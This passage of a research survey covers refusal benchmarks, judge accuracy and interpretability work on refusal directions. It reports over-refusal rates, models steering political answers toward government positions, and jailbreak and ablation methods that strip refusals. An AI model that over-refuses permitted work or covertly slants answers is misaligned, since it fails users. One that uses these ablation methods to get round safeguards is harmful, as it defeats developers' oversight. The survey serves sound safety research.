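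Small changes in the set-up also affect the rate. A system prompt that stressed safety lowered Llama-3 8B's rate from 22% to 9%. Leaving out the template markers raised Llama-2 7B's from 14% to 44% but didn't change Llama-3 8B's. These differences are as large as many of the gaps between families, so published scores are comparable only if the researchers used the same settings.

### The 2024 ranking

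The study covers 56 models, whose fulfilment rates range from about 5% to over 90%. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 were below 10%, 27 models were between 20% and 50%, and eight, including several from Mistral, fulfilled more than half the requests. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about the same developers' current models, but it is still useful evidence of how much refusal varies within a family.

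*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that refusal varied less within families than across them. On SORRY-Bench, this holds for the three sizes of Llama-2, which fulfilled 13.9% (7B), 14.6% (13B) and 12.3% (70B) of requests. It doesn't hold across generations. Llama-3 70B fulfilled 35%, almost three times as many as Llama-2 70B, while Google's rate fell from 33% for Gemini Pro to 7% for Gemini 1.5. Versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo also differed, from 27% in June 2023 to 11% that November and 16% in January 2024. The rate can also fall sharply during a single model's post-training, as Latif and colleagues found with OLMo 3 7B. A SORRY-Bench score therefore describes a particular version of a model.

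### How StrongREJECT selects and scores

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for evaluating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it normally refuses. The benchmark has 313 requests, with at least 50 in each of six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. Souly and colleagues wrote about 70% of the requests and took the rest from earlier sources.

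StrongREJECT covers categories that five providers' policies all prohibit, and includes only requests that leading models refused. Each request has a checkable answer that a non-expert could find online within an hour. Checkable answers make it easier to tell a good response from a bad one, and their availability online limits the harm from publishing a model's responses. But because the answers are already online, a high score isn't evidence that a model can give dangerous help beyond what a web search offers.

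This selection almost guarantees that unmodified models score close to zero. Xie and colleagues list four models' published scores on both benchmarks.

| Model | SORRY-Bench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 12.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 28.9% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 27.1% | 4% |
| Dolphin, a Mixtral model trained to remove its refusals | 85.0% | 78% |

They warn against comparing the columns directly, since the settings and metrics differ. But the gap for the first three models is expected given the benchmarks' choice of topics. SORRY-Bench includes a request to draft a lease, for example, while Souly and colleagues say a jailbreak test should leave out a question about a lease because models answer it anyway. StrongREJECT is therefore poor at distinguishing between unmodified model families, but better at showing what happens when something overcomes their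 refusals.

A judge model first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Before applying the formula, the evaluator rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. For an answer that isn't a refusal, with raw ratings $s$ and $c$, the score is therefore

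$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s-1}{4}+\frac{c-1}{4}\right) = \frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Ratings of 3 and 5 give $(3+5-2)/8 = 0.75$. An answer with the lowest possible ratings scores 0. Dividing the raw total by ten would instead give these answers 0.8 and 0.2. If the judge marks the answer as a refusal, the score is 0 whatever the ratings are.

Because the two ratings are averaged, a fluent answer with no content could get 5 for being convincing and 1 for being specific, and so score 0.5. To prevent this, the judge is instructed to count an answer with no specific, helpful information as a refusal. The score's accuracy therefore depends on how well the judge follows that instruction.

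An average over many requests is also ambiguous. A model scores 0.5 if it fully answers half the requests and refuses the rest, or if it answers all of them and every answer is rated 3. The StrongREJECT score therefore differs from an attack success rate, even on the same requests. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, used StrongREJECT prompts but reported the share of harmful answers.

With 313 requests, the average is accurate to within about 0.046 at 90% confidence in the worst case. Souly and colleagues say this is precise enough to compare jailbreaks during development but not to measure a model's robustness definitively.

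### Answers that evade refusal but don't help

Many papers on jailbreaks report success rates close to 100%. Souly and colleagues suspected that these figures counted many useless answers as successes, so they reran an attack with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The published example broke off after a few lines. The complete answers they generated contained only general remarks about planning and testing that nobody could act on.

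Five paid raters then scored answers from four models. The median ratings for 1,361 answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, served as the reference. Searching for stock refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). The StrongREJECT judge overstated harm by only 0.01 on average, and its typical error on a single answer was 0.08.

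Souly and colleagues argue that the answers are worthless because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. This is hard to test with harmful requests to an ordinary chat model, because a poor answer could result from either refusal or reduced ability. To rule out refusal, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, which already answered such requests, and to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusal in ordinary models also tended to lower the quality of the answers.

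This tendency has exceptions, as a few jailbreaks overcame refusal and still produced useful answers. Because of the tendency, though, the share of answers that aren't refusals can differ widely from the share that are harmful. Suppose a jailbroken model gets 100 harmful requests, refuses 20, writes empty answers to 50 and gives real help on 30. Counting stock refusal phrases gives a refusal rate of 20%. SORRY-Bench counts the empty answers as refusals too, which gives 70%. Subtracting the phrase-based rate from 100% would give the attack an 80% success rate, although the model helped with only 30% of the requests.

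### How well judges agree with people

To compare judges, Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 answers themselves, 16 for each request. Half the answers were to the plain requests and half to the rewritten ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two sides agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters because 69.6% of the labels are refusals. A judge that called every answer a refusal would agree with people about 70% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. Pairs of human labellers reached 0.905 on average.

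The table gives kappa for seven judges and the share of each kind of answer they labelled correctly. The last column, calculated from those shares, is the fulfilment rate each judge would report for a model whose true rate is 30%.

| Judge | Kappa | Refusals correct | Fulfilments correct | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.374 | 74.5% | 65.9% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.408 | 85.7% | 53.7% | 26% |
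| HarmBench classifier | 0.525 | 97.2% | 48.5% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 0.606 | 73.8% | 97.7% | 48% |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0.789 | 96.5% | 79.6% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.810 | 91.1% | 93.4% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.838 | 95.0% | 89.0% | 30% |

The same answers could produce a fulfilment rate of 17% or 48%, depending on the judge. A judge can also reach a plausible rate while misclassifying many answers. Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4o would both report 26%, but Llama Guard 2 misses almost half the fulfilments and reaches that rate by wrongly counting refusals as fulfilments.

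These error rates are averages over easy and hard answers, so they aren't a reliable way to correct published scores. The fine-tuned Mistral judge that Xie and colleagues used for their ranking mislabelled 8.9% of refusals overall, but it labelled only 5.2% of Claude 2.1's answers as fulfilment, so it must make fewer mistakes on that model's refusals than on refusals in general.

The fine-tuned judges' training data included labelled answers to the same 440 requests, so their high agreement may not carry over to other benchmarks. Even on SORRY-Bench, the Mistral judge sometimes misclassified a harmless bulleted list as help, or an answer with a closing disclaimer as a refusal. An ablated model may write answers that judges misclassify for other reasons.

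The more recent *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers to jailbreaks. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu gave them all the same one. JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate on the first set, JailbreakQR. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers, followed by StrongREJECT's rubric at 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier at 88.3%. JADES's lead over StrongREJECT is 11 answers, which could be chance, and the team behind JADES also built JailbreakQR. However, JADES also led on the second set, which came from the developers of a rival judge.

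That second set, JailMeter-Eva, contains no explicit refusals. People judged 73 of its 330 answers to be successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labeled every answer a failure would be right 77.9% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time. Its precision and F1 score imply that it labeled 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. An attack success rate based on its labels would be 26% rather than 22%. The difference is small because most of its 48 mistakes cancel out. JADES made 16 mistakes and StrongREJECT made 23.

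The HarmBench classifier did well here and in Souly and colleagues' comparison, but on SORRY-Bench it recognised fewer than half of the responses that fulfilled a request. This is probably because its developers trained it to recognise harmful behaviour, while SORRY-Bench also counts ordinary legal or medical advice as fulfilment. A judge's accuracy on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

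### Policies, public requests and answer formats

GPT-4o's fulfilment rate on SORRY-Bench was 30%, compared with 11% for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, although OpenAI had put more work into GPT-4o's safety. Xie and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to OpenAI's policy on what the model should answer. OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024, describes how its models should behave and permits discussion of adult topics and general information on legal, medical and financial questions. GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult content but refused every request for sexually explicit text, as the document prescribes.

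Gemini 1.5 Flash had the opposite policy on advice and refused all 50 requests in that domain, in line with Google's guideline against harmful factual inaccuracies. Answering them would have added 11 percentage points to its fulfilment rate, which was below 10%. Comparing developers therefore requires scores for each topic alongside each developer's own rules. Souly and colleagues avoided part of the problem by restricting their test to topics that everyone prohibits. But rules change, and the paper notes that OpenAI had recently dropped its ban on military uses.

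Developers can include public benchmark requests in training data, deliberately or by accident, and a model may then refuse those requests without having become more careful about similar ones. Xie and colleagues don't know how serious this problem is for safety benchmarks, but they restrict access to their dataset and suggest keeping a private set of requests. Writing new requests on the same 44 topics would test for the problem directly, since a model that had only learned to refuse the public requests should refuse the new ones less often.

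The required answer format can also suppress refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each question with and without the answer options. With the options, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama refused in at least six of ten open-ended attempts. The models also chose the right letter about as often on those questions as on others.

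Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the multiple-choice test counts only the first token and misses any refusal that follows the letter. But Llama's activations also differed between the two formats. On questions that it usually refused in open form, the cosine similarity between its activations and a refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12, but with options it fell below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The instruction to answer with a letter mattered most. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the attention heads that contributed most to the letter, the probability of a token that typically opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, though a rise to 5% leaves most of the effect unexplained, and the evidence from Qwen was weaker.

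SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT both use open-ended answers and so avoid this problem. A developer's overall safety score may not, if it includes multiple-choice tests.

### Over-refusal needs its own test

Goody-2, a chatbot that refuses every request, would get a perfect score on both benchmarks. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend testing over-refusal separately with a benchmark such as XSTest or OR-Bench.

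XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. A safe prompt may contain a word with a second, violent meaning, use a violent figure of speech, or ask about a historical event. A model that responds to alarming words rather than to the meaning of the request will refuse many of the safe prompts. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, SFT greatly increased such refusals, which scores on harmful requests can't measure.

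XSTest covers only one kind of over-refusal. It leaves out harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as the translations that Maskey and colleagues tested. In SORRY-Bench's advice topics, a refusal to draft a lease counts in a model's favour, but a developer who permits legal advice would call it over-refusal.

### Steering instead of refusing

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (March 2026), Frank argues that refusal counts miss models that answer a question but control the answer's content. Frank asked nine open-weight models 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. A judge model rated each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (only repeats the Chinese government's position).

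| Model | Release | Refusals out of 16 | Average rating of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

The models' answers to matched questions about Western history averaged about 1. By these ratings, Qwen3.5 is the most heavily steered of the three generations, though it would appear to answer freely in an audit that counted only refusals.

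The evidence for a trend is weaker than the evidence for steering. Frank describes refusals as falling to zero over the generations, but they rose first, and each change involves only three or four answers. The ratings also come from a single judge that seems to find political slant too often. In a separate set of 96 answers, it labelled 43 as politically evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14 of them. The evidence for steering includes a human review of 32 Chinese-language answers from Qwen2.5 7B, in which people classed 94% as propaganda and none as refusals.

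Frank studied political questions, and the argument only partly applies to harmful requests. A model might respond to a harmful request by steering the user towards something harmless. A keyword list would count that answer as compliance, while SORRY-Bench would count it as a refusal because it doesn't help. The risk for SORRY-Bench is in topics such as conspiracy theories and fake news, where the request asks for slanted text. Neither benchmark checks whether answers to ordinary political questions are accurate, so a low fulfilment rate can't be used to tell whether a model steers users on those questions.

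### The same score from different mechanisms

A benchmark records answers, and different internal mechanisms can produce the same answers. In Winninger's tests, the 8B and 14B Qwen 3 models started with the same HarmBench score, but removing directions had a much larger effect on the 8B model.

Scores for separate topics don't show whether a model refuses through one mechanism or many. A model that refuses terrorism requests and answers legal ones could have a mechanism for each topic, or a single signal that responds strongly to terrorism and weakly to legal questions, with refusal starting above some threshold. A model that refuses all 44 topics at the same rate could still be using many separate mechanisms.

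Scores on plain requests are also a poor guide to token depth. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Llama-2 70B fulfilled fewer plain requests than Gemma 7B (12% against 18%), but it fulfilled more when the answer started with a short preset opening (70% against 37%).

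## How post-training changes where refusal sits

Two models can refuse equally often through different mechanisms, and the way developers trained them is an obvious possible cause. Released model families are poor evidence on this because Llama, Qwen and Gemma differ in pretraining data, architecture, safety data and training method all at once. For example, Llama-2 kept more of its refusals than Qwen after directional ablation, but much of the gap disappeared without the system prompts, which makes it hard to credit the gap to Llama-2's preference optimisation. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of a training method has to start from one base model and change only the training.

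### Three training methods on three base models

In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tried to do this with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained each base model by plain SFT, by ORPO, and by SFT with reasoning, in which the example answers first explain whether the request is harmful. The table gives attack success on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, some direct and some disguised, and over-refusal on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest.

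| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Attack success | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Over-refusal | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Attack success | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Over-refusal | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

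Plain SFT did worst on both measures in every model. ORPO had the lowest attack success, although its lead over SFT with reasoning in Qwen is well within the margin of error. These figures contradict an appendix to the paper, which attributes the largest reduction to SFT with reasoning.

The ORPO result doesn't show that preference training works better, because the training data differed. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 prompts, apparently all from BeaverTails. If so, safety prompts made up a fifth of the SFT data and all of the ORPO data, which alone could explain the lower attack success.

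The two kinds of SFT are easier to compare because they used the same prompts. Adding reasoning cut attack success by 28 points in Llama and 23 in Gemma, and it reduced over-refusal in all three models. It helped much less on WildJailbreak's adversarially worded prompts, where attack success fell by 2.5 points in Llama and 5.6 in Gemma but rose by 1.3 in Qwen. Only the Gemma change is clearly larger than the margin of error.

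### How activation patching works

Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find out which parts of each model cause refusal. The experimenter runs the model on a harmful prompt and a harmless one, then repeats the harmful run with one activation copied in from the harmless run. If the model becomes less likely to refuse, the replaced activation was contributing to refusal.

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the score of the most likely refusal token minus the score of the most likely compliance token. The effect of a patch is

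$$\Delta = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{patched}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}}$$

Suppose $\mathcal{L}$ is 4 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one. A patch that lowers it from 4 to 1 has an effect of $(1-4)/(-2-4) = 0.5$, so it moves the model halfway to its behaviour on the harmless prompt. A patch that raises it to 5 has an effect of $(5-4)/(-2-4)$, or about −0.17, which means the original activation was suppressing refusal.

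Unlike directional ablation, patching replaces the entire activation at one location, including any information about the prompt's subject. It can show which layer, attention head or MLP matters for refusal, but not how many directions refusal occupies there.

Nguyen and colleagues patched every layer using 256 pairs of prompts and kept the five layers with the largest effects. Patching every head in those layers would be slow, so they first estimated the effects with attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$. The estimate can have the wrong sign, so they used it only to choose heads, then patched those heads and the MLPs exactly.

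### Layer profiles

Patching had its largest effect in late layers in every model and under every method, partly because of how the effect is measured. The model computes its next token from the final value of the residual stream. Replacing that value at the position where the answer starts also replaces everything earlier layers wrote there, so $\Delta$ would be 1 in any model, wherever the decision took place.

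The steering experiments are another reason for caution. Nguyen and colleagues strengthened refusal in the reasoning-trained Gemma model by adding its refusal direction to some layers. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 36.0% to 17.2% when they chose the layers where the direction was longest, but only from 38.0% to 32.8% when they chose the layers with the largest patching effects.

The length of the refusal direction gives a second profile. Activations grow from layer to layer, so Nguyen and colleagues divided the length by the average length of the activations in the same layer. In Llama and Qwen, the direction from plain SFT or ORPO was longest roughly 60% to 85% of the way through the network and then shrank. After SFT with reasoning, it grew gradually and had no sharp peak. In Gemma, the ORPO direction instead kept growing into the late layers, and the reasoning model had two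 separate groups of layers with high values.

The paper describes the gradual profile as distributed refusal. "Distributed" here means spread over layers, a third meaning in addition to spread over directions and spread over components. A refusal signal could be present in every layer and still lie along a single direction in each.

The angles between directions were more consistent across the three models. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the directions from plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, because directions estimated from resampled prompts had similarities above 0.9 in Llama and Gemma. Differences in training data are also an unlikely explanation, because ORPO was the method with different prompts, not SFT with reasoning.

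The shift away from the base model agrees with an earlier study, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). According to Nguyen and colleagues, that study found that post-training changes the refusal direction but keeps the base model's representations of knowledge. However, the "refusal direction" in a base model may mostly represent harm or subject matter, because the difference in means can be computed whether or not the model refuses.

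Part of the difference between SFT with reasoning and the other methods could come from where the measurements were taken. After this training, Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, so the end of the prompt is much further from the refusal than in the other models. But position can't explain the whole pattern, because Llama often refused direct harmful requests without visible reasoning and its direction also grew gradually.

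### Attention heads and MLPs

Researchers have often traced refusal to a small part of a model. Besides the work on about 50 attention heads in Llama, Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which about 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on safety. Their own results suggest that which parts matter depends on both the model and its training. The effects in the table are strongest in the late layers they examined.

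| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head, −0.33 | Last MLP, +0.90 | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Similar positive effects throughout | One MLP, −0.44, and another, +0.25 | Similar positive effects throughout |
| Qwen3-8B | MLPs that promote refusal | One MLP, −0.36 | One MLP, +0.48; strongest head, +0.19 |

After SFT with reasoning, effects were uneven and dominated by MLPs in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and the paper treats this pattern as characteristic of reasoning. But Qwen's MLPs dominated under every training method, so only the Llama and Gemma results are evidence that training caused the MLP dominance. The strongest MLP also promotes refusal in Llama but suppresses it in Gemma and Qwen, so the mechanisms are unlikely to be the same.

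The signs also matter for the paper's concern about concentration. Llama after plain SFT is its main example of refusal that depends on attention heads, but the head with the largest effect works against refusal, so disabling it should make the model refuse more. This head suppressed refusal less in the two models with lower attack success, with effects of −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO, though a comparison of three models is only suggestive. The clearest case of concentration that an attacker could exploit is Llama after SFT with reasoning, where a single MLP has an effect of +0.90.

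Nguyen and colleagues also use these profiles to explain which disguises work on which model. After plain SFT, Llama gave harmful answers to 65% of role-play prompts, and Gemma was similarly weak against them. They attribute both results to a reliance on attention heads, but by their own measurements Gemma's refusal was spread evenly over heads and MLPs. Qwen was more vulnerable to encoded requests than to role-play, but its base model already failed on more than 70% of the encoded requests, so post-training didn't create that weakness. They tested only 60 prompts for each type of disguise.

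### The claim that no method meets three goals

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method they tested meets three goals at once: refusal shouldn't depend on a few components, strengthening it shouldn't reduce general ability, and small, local edits should be enough to correct it. They call this a trilemma, in which progress on one goal sets back another. None of their nine trained models clearly meets all three goals, but that isn't enough to establish a trade-off.

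Gemma after ORPO comes close to meeting the goals. Its refusal is spread evenly, and adding the refusal direction left its accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions between 44% and 47%. Steering whole layers away from refusal cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success on WildJailbreak rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The model fails the third goal only if the edit must be as small as one attention head, because steering a single head didn't reduce over-refusal.

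Some of the conflict between the first and third goals follows from their definitions. If many components each contribute a little to refusal, editing one of them can't do much to correct it.

Nguyen and colleagues judge the second goal less consistently. They define it as keeping general ability when steering makes the model safer, but then fault ORPO for over-refusal and SFT with reasoning for longer answers. Llama does seem to fail the test as defined, since its accuracy fell from 28.5–35.5% to 0–4% under strong steering. However, the questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a score of 0% means that the model stopped giving valid answers. Nguyen and colleagues think the text became incoherent. The model may also have refused the questions, as one would expect after strong steering towards refusal.

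All these results come from one size of each model, between 8 and 9 billion parameters, and a single run of each steering test. Two runs of the same Gemma ORPO model under matched settings gave different outcomes on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. Differences of a few points between methods therefore need repeated runs to confirm them.

### One refusal direction through several training stages

Comparing checkpoints of a single model removes differences in architecture and pretraining. Andrey Labunets's *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (August 2026) compares released checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a smaller predecessor of OLMo 3. They include the base model, the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR, and the final Instruct model. Labunets estimated a refusal direction in each and counted how many of 60 AdvBench requests the model refused before and after removing that direction.

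The base model refused few requests, and ablation changed almost nothing. This is weak evidence that it has no refusal direction, because there were few refusals for ablation to remove. Adding the direction to harmless prompts would be a better test.

All the later checkpoints refused nearly every request before ablation. Removing the refusal direction had a clear effect after SFT and a substantially larger one after DPO, after RLVR and in the final model. But the directions from SFT onwards were all closely aligned with the final model's, and the profiles of their lengths and stable ranks across layers largely overlapped.

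Ablation worked better on the later checkpoints even though the direction and its stable rank, which measures how many directions carry the refusal activity, looked much the same. DPO may have made the model depend more on a direction that SFT had already created, or it may have weakened some other route to refusal. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show that DPO as a method caused the change, because the checkpoints differ in their data and number of updates, and Labunets presents the result as descriptive. The ablation figures also favour an attacker, because the same 60 requests were used to estimate the direction and to test it.

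### Why repeated openings concentrate the training signal

Labunets suggests that refusal ends up in so few directions because many refusals in training data begin with the same token, so the training examples all push the model the same way.

Suppose a training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal whose first token is $r$. The model computes a score for each possible token $k$ from the dot product of its final activation $h$ with a vector $w_k$ for that token, and turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. SFT reduces the loss $-\log p_r$, and the gradient of this loss with respect to $h$ is

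$$g = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r$$

Training pushes in the opposite direction, towards $w_r$ and away from the tokens the model currently predicts. If all the refusals start with the same token, $-w_r$ appears in every gradient, whether the request is about weapons, fraud or malware. The gradients then tend to point in similar directions, unless the first term varies a lot between requests.

Labunets measures the variety of openings with a matrix that has a row for each refusal, containing a 1 in the column of its first token and 0 elsewhere. Its squared singular values are the counts $c_k$ of the different first tokens, which add up to the number of refusals $N$. The stable rank is therefore

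$$\frac{N}{\max_k c_k}$$

The measure is 1 if all 80 refusals start with the same token, and 16 if 16 different tokens each open five refusals. If one token opens 65 refusals and 15 others open one each, it is only $80/65$, or about 1.2. Rare alternatives therefore make little difference, and a high value requires refusals to be spread evenly across first tokens.

The gradients vary less than the openings do, because each gradient also pushes the model away from what it would have said instead. In a toy model with perpendicular token vectors of length 1, suppose the model starts with one particular helpful token 90% of the time and with each of two refusal openings 5% of the time. With coordinates in the order first opening, second opening, helpful token, the two possible gradients are $(-0.95, 0.05, 0.9)$ and $(0.05, -0.95, 0.9)$. Their cosine similarity is about 0.42. If the two openings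 are equally common in the data, they have a stable rank of 2, but the gradients have a stable rank of only $2/1.42$, or about 1.4. With 16 equally common openings that share the remaining 10%, the gradients' stable rank is only about 2.1.

These gradients are at the last layer, and training changes weights rather than activations. If $J$ is the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on an activation with gradient $g$, one step of size $\eta$ changes that activation by roughly $-\eta J J^\top g$. $J$ differs between prompts, so it could spread out gradients that started close together. Labunets proves that if a single matrix links the gradients at two layers for every prompt, stable rank can't change by more than a factor of $\kappa^2$ between those layers, where $\kappa$ is the matrix's condition number (its largest stretch divided by its smallest). Real models don't meet this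 condition exactly, so the proof shows how the effect could travel back through the network but doesn't establish that it does.

Measurements on the final OLMo-2 model partly support the explanation. Labunets took one small training step on each example and recorded how the activations moved. Steps on refusals moved the middle-layer activations along the refusal direction, while steps on compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The main axis of these changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, and their stable rank was between about 1 and 3, close to that of the refusal activations. Because the steps start from a finished model, they show that refusal training would now push activations along this direction, but they are only indirect evidence that such training created it.

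The derivation covers only SFT and only the first token of the answer. Lyu and colleagues argue that the opening gets the strongest gradient, so focusing on the first token is a reasonable simplification. Training's emphasis on the opening limits token depth, and it may also help concentrate refusal in a few directions.

### From 1 to 16 ways to begin a refusal

Labunets tested the explanation in three experiments that varied the number of distinct first tokens from 1 to 16. In the first, Labunets kept the model's weights fixed, paired the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals that had more or fewer different openings, and computed the gradients. Their stable rank rose with the number of openings. It soon levelled off in the last layer, as in the toy model, but was on average 2.3 times as high in a middle layer (range 1.9 to 2.5). This confirms the step from openings to gradients but doesn't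 test what happens to refusal.

The second experiment also kept the weights fixed and compared groups of 80 prompts whose refusals in the dataset had different numbers of openings. In groups with more openings, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and removing one direction increased harmful answers less. The effect on refusals themselves was slight. But each group contained different prompts, and a group with more varied refusals may also contain more varied requests, which alone could raise the stable rank and make removing one direction less effective.

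Only the third experiment trained the model. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions, which the Instruct model normally answers, and fine-tuned separate copies to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Labunets then compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more first tokens had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed the refusal direction. The largest loss at any point in training was 22 of the 40 questions (55 percentage points) with 8 first tokens and 15 questions (37.5 points) with 16.

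This experiment is the best evidence that varied openings make refusal harder to remove, because the questions stayed the same. But it was small and used one small model that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The copies also needed different numbers of training steps to reach 60%, and the effect of ablation changed considerably during training. Labunets removed only one direction at a time, so an attacker who removed several might do as well against varied openings as against a repeated one. The paper says that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

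The openings may also explain part of what Nguyen and colleagues found. An answer that starts with reasoning has a different first token from a plain refusal. Labunets's argument implies that this change alone could give the model a different refusal direction, whether or not it learns to reason about harm. Neither paper includes the test that would distinguish between these explanations, which is to train on answers with the same opening but no useful reasoning.

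### When later training removes refusal

Post-training can also weaken refusal that an earlier stage put in place. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (July 2026), Lu, Tang and Cavallaro measured this loss as the drop in refusal rate between SFT and the next stage. After SFT, the version of OLMo-2 1B that had finished pretraining on web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests, and the version that had finished on safety text refused 88.2%. DPO then lowered these rates by 32.2 and 24.0 percentage points, respectively.

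This DPO stage used general preference pairs, whereas Nguyen and colleagues greatly reduced harmful answers in their experiments by using ORPO on pairs from a safety dataset. Preference training therefore has no fixed effect on refusal, and a paper that names the method without describing the pairs may omit the more important fact.

Reinforcement learning on arithmetic also reduced refusal, although nothing in the training concerned harmful requests. Lu and colleagues trained both versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a reward for correct answers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 in the safety version. RLVR doesn't always have this effect, since the RLVR checkpoint that Labunets tested still refused nearly all the AdvBench requests.

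Safety text preserved more refusal when it came last in pretraining. Lu and colleagues gave two other versions of the model the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. DPO then lowered refusal on XSTest's unsafe prompts by 34.8 points when the safety text came last and by 50.7 points when it came first. Four other kinds of text at the end of pretraining gave less consistent protection or none, so extra pretraining in general doesn't explain the result.

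The effect may not carry over to released models, which usually train on trillions of tokens. Safety text in the final 500 million tokens of pretraining reduced the loss by 9.1 points on the full test sets when it followed 49 billion other tokens, but by only 0.5 points when it followed about 4 trillion. Matching the original proportion at that scale would take roughly 40 billion tokens of safety text. The safety version of OLMo-2 also refused more harmless prompts on OR-Bench, but the same experiment with Pythia, another model family, reproduced the protection without this increase.

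Measurements inside the two OLMo-2 versions didn't explain why one kept more of its refusals. DPO changed their weights by almost exactly the same amount, and their activations along a refusal direction weren't clearly different. That direction could still matter in both versions.

### Why the same method gives different results

The effect of a post-training method can depend on the starting model. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compares several models after SFT and again after DPO. Two columns in its results table appear to be refusal rates on benign and harmful prompts. If so, DPO raised Llama's refusal rate from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful prompts and from 22.0% to 31.3% on benign ones. It lowered the 7B Qwen model's rate from 92.4% to 89.5% on harmful prompts and from 18.6% to 13.7% on benign ones. Both rates also fell in a smaller Qwen model. None of these three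 models refused more harmful prompts and fewer benign ones after DPO.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, October 2026) found larger differences in models that take both images and text, but for another kind of refusal. It tested the models on 900 harmless questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying image. A good response to these is to abstain, so the results may not apply to harmful requests. The table gives the share of questions on which each model abstained without any added instruction to do so. SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO that needs no frozen reference model.

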